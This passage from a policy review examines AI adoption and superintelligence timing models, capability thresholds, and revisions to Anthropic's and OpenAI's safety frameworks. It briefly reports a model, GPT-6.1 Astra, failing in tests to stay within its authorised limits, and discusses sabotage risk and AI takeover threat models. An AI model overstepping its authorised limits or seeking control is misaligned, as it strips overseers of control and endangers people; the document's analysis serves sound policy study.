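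Winter and Bullock, who wrote that paper, recommend keeping as many options open as possible. They argue that governments, whether optimistic or pessimistic about AI, should build the capacity to oversee it now. RAND's review of AI forecasts recommended much the same. But this capacity doesn't restrict anything by itself. A government with excellent testers still has to decide whether to license a system before they finish testing it.

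### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman worked out how fast a society should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses, which a "disaster" would reveal at an unpredictable date. Sectors that have already switched may then be unable to go back.

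A planner in this model should adopt gradually even if she cares only about expected output, not risk. She allows the technology first in sectors where it could do the least damage. Each year without a disaster makes her more confident that none is coming, so she extends it to riskier sectors. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

In an example by Acemoglu and Lensman, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if it does, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one lies ahead falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. They also assume that if the disaster happened, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6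 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At the model's discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent annually, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. In the short run, faster growth can still favour more adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

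These results depend on several assumptions:

- The damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits and grows with its abilities.
- Some sectors can't switch back.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology.
- There is no rival country that might adopt it first.

If the damage is smaller than the benefits, adoption should be faster when growth is faster. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse. They warn that nobody knows the values of the main parameters, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

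Their argument for regulation is less sensitive to the exact numbers. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early, and the first to adopt may be those whose products harm others most. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. A "regulatory sandbox" can correct it by letting low-risk sectors choose freely and barring high-risk sectors until a set date. Regulators need some idea of which sectors are dangerous, but they don't have to estimate the right tax for each one.

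### If harm appears only in use

Gans (2024) reached a different answer in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing the assumption about learning. He points out that Acemoglu and Lensman let a society learn about a technology without using it, as if researchers could find the dangers in a laboratory. If the dangers appear only in use, a society learns nothing about them by waiting.

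His model has two periods, and we take the numbers from the licensing example. In each period, full adoption gains 10 if the technology is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 20 per cent. For simplicity, we ignore discounting and assume that laboratory research would certainly find any harm by the end of the first period. If only use can reveal harm, the chance of detecting it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

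| How people learn about harm | Best first step if adoption is reversible | Best first step if adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt fully (worth 10) | Adopt about two-thirds (worth 4.7) |
| In the laboratory | Adopt fully (worth 10) | Adopt nothing yet (worth 8) |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice fits the bottom right-hand cell, where waiting gives up one period's gain and avoids a permanent loss. In the cell above it, the regulator learns nothing while she waits, and if she allows full adoption, she learns everything too late to act on it. Partial adoption is a compromise between waiting and full adoption.

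Learning through use can even justify adopting a technology that is expected to do more harm than good at first. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period. But if adoption is reversible, the regulator then keeps the technology only if it is safe, which adds 7 on average in the second. Learning therefore raises the highest chance of harm she should accept from 25 to 40 per cent.

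The right model depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory learning to work when a product behaves in use much as it did in testing, as medicines and building materials often do. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. An AI tutor might pass every test and still make students less willing to study. But Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he considers comparable to the harms of earlier information technology. Learning through use is a poor way to find out whether a system can cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would have to happen first. For that kind of danger, the case for testing before release remains strong even though tests are imperfect.

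Other economists have proposed intermediate arrangements. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first decide whether to release a system immediately or run a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that taxes alone don't achieve the best outcome, partly because the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs about the risks. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting the technology in advance. Liability is less useful for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

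### Can demanding evidence favour delay?

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want governments to regulate harms that researchers have shown to be real. Rules based on speculation may address the wrong problem, hold back useful products and prove hard to repeal. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who made this case in *Science* in 2025, want governments to use policy to produce evidence rather than wait for it, through testing before release, monitoring of harm afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who examine AI systems.

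Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can bias policy. Harms that are easy to measure or have happened before will meet the standard sooner than harms that are diffuse or unprecedented. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to disclose. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to postpone regulation. The paper recommends that governments start with rules that reveal more about the risks, such as duties to register systems, report incidents and allow audits.

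The two camps therefore agree on much, and mainly dispute what should happen before the evidence arrives. In the licensing example, the step stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 25 per cent. Requiring strong proof of either harm or safety favours whatever happens by default. A government that refuses only when it is 95 per cent sure of harm would license a technology with a 90 per cent chance of being harmful, and lose 26 on average. One that licenses only when it is 95 per cent sure of safety, a rule that resembles a strong precautionary principle, would refuse a technology with a 10 per cent chance of harm, and give up an average gain of 6. The first mistake is worse here because the possible loss is three times the possible gain.

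### Thresholds as single-factor rules

A capability threshold is an if-then promise. If a model can do some dangerous thing, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or must not proceed. Whether the rule applies depends only on what the model can do, not on how much it would earn or what a competitor is doing.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as clear internal triggers, backed by promises to withhold a model if the safeguards are missing. He says companies resist such rules because they limit managers' discretion and their room to bargain with regulators and competitors. If a threshold gives false alarms, people stop believing in it and press the company to relax it, while a threshold set too high lets harm build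 up unnoticed.

A fixed threshold also depends on an estimate of the stakes, which can become outdated. The 25 per cent limit in the licensing example assumes a gain of 10 and a loss of 30. If the possible loss rises to 90, the limit should fall to 10 per cent. If the gain rises to 30 and the loss stays at 30, the limit should rise to 50 per cent. A company that never updates its limit will sometimes follow an outdated rule, but if it recalculates whenever the stakes seem to change, it can find a reason to raise the limit just as a valuable model approaches it.

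### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised that, regardless of what other developers did, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability.

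Deciding whether a model had reached a threshold was difficult. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out this level of capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide standards alone. Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this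 had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

When Anthropic must delay a "highly capable" model now depends partly on the competitor's position. The term was defined in February as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
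| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| None of these | No specific promise to delay |

Regular risk reports must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is much closer to weighing all the considerations together than the old rule, which made safeguards a condition that benefits and competition could not outweigh.

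Anthropic's reasoning resembles the licensing example with a dangerous rival, where waiting is worth 6.4 if the rival also waits and −4.4 if it doesn't. The reasoning's weakness is the burden of proof, because both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether the promises apply. When the evidence is weak, the appendix requires nothing, so a company that doubts its rivals' intentions can go ahead, and its rivals can reason the same way about it.

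The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much. In a follow-up, thezvi added that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. This loss of trust is harmful even if the new policy is better reasoned. Competitors and governments have little reason to restrain themselves in return for a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

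Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April, it clarified that it could pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. That version also revised the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

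In October, Anthropic said that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company then went further than its written rules seemed to require. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular risk.

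*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, which came eleven days after they began trading. The pause is evidence that a company under commercial pressure can hold back without a fixed threshold, at least when investors approve. But outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy, and they can't use the policy to tell when the pause should end. Amodei also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outside organisations, which would reduce each company's worry that its rivals will carry on while it pauses.

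### OpenAI's Critical designation

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for dangerous abilities. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha regards a similar provision at Anthropic as a relaxation of commitments, not an improvement in safety.

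OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold before proving that it had. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026 treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and that the company had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. *Path to Astra*, published in September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

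Two days after the designation, OpenAI began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company planned to expand access to the model's cyber abilities and loosen the safeguards on them through its Daybreak programme. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities at first, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI evidently considered the abilities useful to some customers but dangerous if misused. The threshold made special safeguards necessary, but the company still had to judge whether the ones it had were enough.

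OpenAI treated Astra's successor differently. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A capability threshold measures what a model can do, not how it behaves, so a company that checked only abilities could have released GPT-6.1 Astra on the same terms as Astra. The decision therefore illustrates how a consideration outside the main threshold can change the result, although press reports reveal little about what else OpenAI weighed.

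### Fixed thresholds or judgment?

If a company publishes a fixed threshold, with the test, the score and the consequence, its employees, regulators and competitors can check whether it kept its word. Competitors are also more likely to hold back if they can predict that the company will. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avert a shared disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. Clear thresholds could reduce that uncertainty, provided several developers adopt similar ones.

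A threshold also protects people from their own reasoning. Managers who have spent heavily on a model will find arguments for releasing it, many of them clever. Karnofsky's drunk man is safer with a limit he set while sober. But a rule can loosen through steps that each seem reasonable, as Anthropic's changelog shows. In 2024, the company lengthened the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six and replaced some specified tests with a general argument about safety. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of insiders that its security measures had to withstand. Some later changes made the policy stricter, such as giving the Trust power to request external reviews, but the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of competitors.

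The case for judgment is strongest where nobody can measure what matters. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to mark the point at which AI starts to improve itself dramatically, and the company revised the threshold's definition in both April and July 2026. A precise test of something else would be easy to check but could miss the danger. Developers also face dangers that their thresholds did not cover, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic says that its old lists of required controls became too rigid, and that it now prefers to ask what argument a developer would have to make for a system's safety.

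A threshold can be fixed without making the whole decision automatic. A company whose model crosses it could be required to stop by default, and to continue only after publishing its reasons and getting an outside body to approve them. The company could also apply the rule whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Stopping by default goes further than RAND's triggers for reassessment, because the model stays on hold while people deliberate. It gives up some flexibility for safety, which seems a good trade when a mistaken release is much worse than a mistaken delay. But a company that can rewrite the rule by itself can remove the default, so the threshold is much firmer if the law or an outside body controls it.

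### Can anyone check a decision-maker's judgment?

If people keep the final judgment, others need a way to tell whether those people understand the decision. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that companies decide under time pressure and that AI can now write much of the paperwork. A polished safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) may no longer be evidence that anyone has thought it through.

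Their method requires a decision-maker to sign a statement that she understands four things well enough:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong
- why she is making this decision instead of an alternative one

She should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, challenge it, say what would have to change in it, and predict what would happen if circumstances changed. For instance, an executive might have to defend the safety case without help from an AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI wrote. She can rely on experts for parts she can't reconstruct herself, but she must identify those parts and explain why she trusts the experts.

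She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand, recording how well she grasps each point and whether the decision depends on it. She may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. But if the whole case depends on an assumption she only partly understands, she has to resolve the doubt, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. The method combines broad judgment with a condition that can block a decision by itself.

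Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two cases. In the first, a fictional robotics company is deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code. The second is the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where the uncertainty and the stakes are far greater. The researchers report that the method was workable and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the decision as well as the safety argument. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. Even a reliable test would not solve the problem of incentives, since an executive can understand a risk and still accept it because a competitor is close behind.

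## What do the approaches say about the timing of superintelligence?

Delay can make a dangerous technology safer, but people may die in the meantime whom the technology could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived far longer if superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) had arrived in time to cure them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the sake of people now alive, and the answer is often surprisingly high. His older argument about astronomical waste favoured far longer delays, mainly because he counted everyone who might ever live.

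### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

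If x is the probability of failure, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore gives a higher life expectancy whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If ageing were incurable and success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation but will die without treatment. The patient's situation differs from Russian roulette, the comparison others have made, because a roulette player would be safe if he declined to play.

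At a risk of 97 per cent, nearly all of the expected years of life come from a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years. That probability is far too high for this to be a case of Pascal's mugging.

The highest acceptable risk is much lower under different assumptions. If ordinary medical research had an even chance of bringing the same 1,400 years to people now alive, never launching would be worth 720 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be 49 per cent. Without that medical prospect, it would also be 49 per cent if a failed launch, instead of killing people, left them in a condition as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good. Bostrom later considers medical breakthroughs without superintelligence, but he gives no probability for them, and his models include no outcome worse than death.

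### How long to wait

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk of failure falls. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has dropped to

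(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower. For example, if work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 18.6 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, people should wait about eight months.

The table shows the best delay for two starting risks. The columns without discounting follow from this formula. The others come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and use a discount rate of 3 per cent, so a year of life counts for about 3 per cent less for each year further in the future it is.

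| Risk removed each year | Starting at 20%, no discounting | Starting at 20%, discounted | Starting at 50%, no discounting | Starting at 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
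| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 9 months | 9 months | 1 year | 1 year |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. If researchers remove only 1 per cent of a 20 per cent risk each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, while 2.5 per cent of the people who hoped to benefit die that year. If researchers remove 99 per cent a year, they finish most of the work within months. Long delays make sense at rates in between, when waiting reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile but the work takes a long time.

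Launching at the best time in this model can still be extremely dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and progress cuts the remaining risk by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent and life expectancy is about 774 years. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to below 4 per cent, but life expectancy would fall to about 414 years because more than 70 per cent of people would die before the launch.

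### Discounting and risk aversion

Discounting matters more than the short delays in the table suggest. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 72 per cent. Bostrom points out that if the improvement in quality of life is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

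*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models risk aversion by letting each extra year of life add a little less value than the one before, using estimates from health economics. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many remaining years, but would accept it for 2.6 times as many, or about 102 years for a person with 40 left. Many people would surely refuse that bet, so the model's risk aversion is mild. Even so, if life after launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 per cent, it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 72 to about 61 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, it lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 21 per cent.

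A person who thinks that life beyond seventy or so adds little value would delay superintelligence considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that people find a longer life unattractive because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

The best date also differs from person to person. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, progress of 10 per cent a year and no discounting, someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch, since sick, old and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. That is a good argument if the benefits reach them, but he assumes in his models that success lengthens everyone's life. A treatment that only rich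 people could afford would give the poor the same risk of extinction with little in return.

### Racing to the harbour

The rate of safety progress will probably change once researchers have a complete system to study. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes that safety work progresses very fast at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the real system and use its help, and then slows down. In his examples, the risk roughly halves in the first 16 months, then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year, and eventually by only 2 per cent a year.

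In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause in the paper's model is about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent and 16 months if it is 50 per cent. If the decision-maker could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best choice in both cases would be to skip the whole five years and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause.

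He also adds safety tests, whose results can change the decision, so a pause has option value. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. By the first test, safety work has lowered the average to 40 per cent. A pass would lower her estimate to about 24 per cent, and a fail would raise it to about 64 per cent. She should therefore adopt a rule for responding to results instead of choosing a date in advance.

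The advice to hurry before such a pause relies on an assumption about how fast safety would improve during it, which nobody has measured. The people who hurried would also have to be able to stop. Bostrom writes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors, which is too short a lead for a 16-month pause unless the competitors pause too. If one developer speeds up, its competitors may do the same, and everyone could reach AGI with less time to spare.

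Bostrom has doubts about pauses too. A pause could push research towards less careful countries or secret military projects. If computing power kept growing in the meantime, progress could be explosive when the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an oppressive authority, and a temporary ban could become permanent. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

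### Counting future people

The models leave out everyone who does not yet exist. To see how much this matters, we can add future generations to the choice between launching now and never. (This extension is not in Bostrom's paper.) Suppose humanity's future beyond the people now alive is worth F years of life for each of them, and that it survives in full unless a launch fails. Never launching is then worth 40 + F, and launching is worth (1 − x)(1,400 + F). Launching is better only if x is below

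1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F).

The result also depends on whether superintelligence would improve that future. The right-hand column shows the limit if success would double its value.

| F, in life-years per living person | Highest acceptable risk | If success doubles F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 50% |

When F is 1,000,000, the 1,360 years that a living person could gain hardly affect the limit on acceptable risk. If success would make the future 1 per cent better, the limit is about 1.1 per cent. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of losing its future to some other catastrophe that superintelligence would prevent, the limit is about 10 per cent. People who care about future generations can therefore disagree widely about the acceptable risk, depending on what they think would happen without superintelligence.

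With F at 10,000, a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay also rises from eight months to about 24 years. The question of who counts is therefore a crucial consideration in Bostrom's sense, because it can change the recommendation from hurrying to waiting for a generation.

Even a modest concern for future people affects when to launch superintelligence. One reader reprogrammed the timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy for all later generations. In the same case, that sacrifice allows a delay of nearly 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

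In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the view counting only existing people is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament. How much influence it should have depends on the rule for combining views. If someone has 90 per cent credence in it and 10 per cent in a view on which F is 1,000,000, measures both in life-years and takes the average, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.3 per cent. The view in which she has only 10 per cent credence practically determines that limit. In a parliament, delegates for existing people would have nine-tenths of the seats and could insist on a launch within existing people's lifetimes. A delay of around ten years would be a natural compromise, since it removes most of the risk and reduces existing people's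 life expectancy by about a tenth.

### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares oppose any launch in the foreseeable future, mainly because they think the risk is far higher. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't choose exactly which goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. They think a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival and be powerful enough to overcome any resistance. They also argue that engineers couldn't learn from failures as they usually do, because the first one would kill everyone.

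Bostrom reports that they want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date. They still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

Someone who agrees with the two writers about the risk can support a long ban even under Bostrom's assumptions. If the risk is 99 per cent and safety never improves, his model also implies never launching. If safety improves by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 35 years, or 97 years with a discount rate of 3 per cent. Bostrom and the two writers disagree about facts as well as values, because he considers many possible levels of risk and they are confident that only the highest are realistic.

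The model's results depend heavily on differences in risk that no available evidence could measure. With no safety progress and no discounting, the best policy in the model is to launch immediately at a risk of 95 per cent and never to launch at 99 per cent. Anyone who relies on this calculation to reject a ban therefore needs to defend more than the claim that extinction isn't quite certain.

Other people think a 1-in-10 risk would justify an indefinite moratorium. They can't defend that position by appealing to the life expectancy of existing people unless they expect little from superintelligence or discount the future heavily. Concern for future generations easily supports it, as the table shows, provided superintelligence wouldn't improve the future very much.

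### Consent, and a lottery that kills most people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper alarming and objects that it measures only the well-being of people alive today and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care what happens to humanity after their deaths. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only among the living. He expects their concerns to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry it for hers. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

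He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating, but an AI company could expose everyone on Earth to the risk without asking. Requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. People who will die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either, but most people see a difference between failing to rescue someone from old age and putting her life at risk. The comparison with surgery also depends on the patient having chosen the operation.

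Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge has some basis because, although Bostrom says plainly that he is considering only existing people and that no policy follows, his abstract opens by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery before it mentions that restriction. A policymaker who read only the first sentence would misunderstand what the models show.

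Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader imagined killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live 1,400 years. The average is then 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have, so the first model favours the killing. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is worse, because killing 97 per cent of people for certain leaves survivors who can rebuild.

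Bostrom answered that the first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and isn't meant to show which risks are acceptable. He said it omits other important factors, such as how the benefits are distributed. He added that actively killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives.

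These replies show that the lottery and the launch need not be equally wrong. They are more convincing for a government that declines to ban superintelligence than for a company that launches it, since the company does more than allow progress. The same reader pointed out that the objection also applies to the later models. A launch at a risk of 32 per cent has the same average result as a lottery that kills 32 per cent of people, and few would call such a lottery an optimal policy.

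### If the benefit is money

The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about AI that makes people richer. In his model, from the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Society has to decide how long to use it.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it adds is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones measures the value of a year of life in multiples of a person's yearly consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money adds less to a life that is already comfortable. People should stop using AI once the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is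 10%/1%, or 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here means how fast the benefit of extra consumption diminishes.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, money can improve life only up to a limit. In Jones's version with a risk aversion of 2, an average American life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 1 there is no such limit, which is why society accepts a one-in-three chance.

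The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, the stopping point falls to 10/2, or 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should stop using AI immediately, whichever of the three values is right. In the top row, doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, even though Jones says both risk figures are made up.

A modeller's mistake can have similar effects. Houlden extended Jones's model in the forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and reported in August 2025 that an error had affected the table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases.

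Jones makes an exception for AI that extends lives. Longer life and extinction are both measured in years of life, so the falling value of extra money doesn't reduce the benefit, and large risks can become acceptable. This explains most of the gap between his cautious results and Bostrom's. If superintelligence made people very rich but didn't extend their lives, a risk-averse society would accept only a small chance of extinction. The argument for accepting a large chance depends on the prediction that superintelligence would defeat ageing in time for people alive today.

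### Which arrival date should a researcher plan for?

Researchers who want to make AI safer have to decide which arrival date of superintelligence to prepare for. A less likely date may deserve more attention than the most likely one if work aimed at it would do much more good. The research organisation Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected effect of someone's work if superintelligence arrives on a particular date. A researcher should multiply each date's probability by her leverage for that date and compare the results.

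Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers how AI might fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that the earliest date offers the most leverage, because fewer people are preparing for it and AI would be more likely to seize control from humanity. But researchers with more time could understand the problem better, raise more money and train more colleagues.

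Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. The note's two authors separately estimated how good that future would be in each case, on a scale where 1 is nearly ideal.

| Research fully automated by | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both give 2035 the highest value. They fear that a sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and that by 2045 authoritarian governments would have more influence. (The first author's published figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

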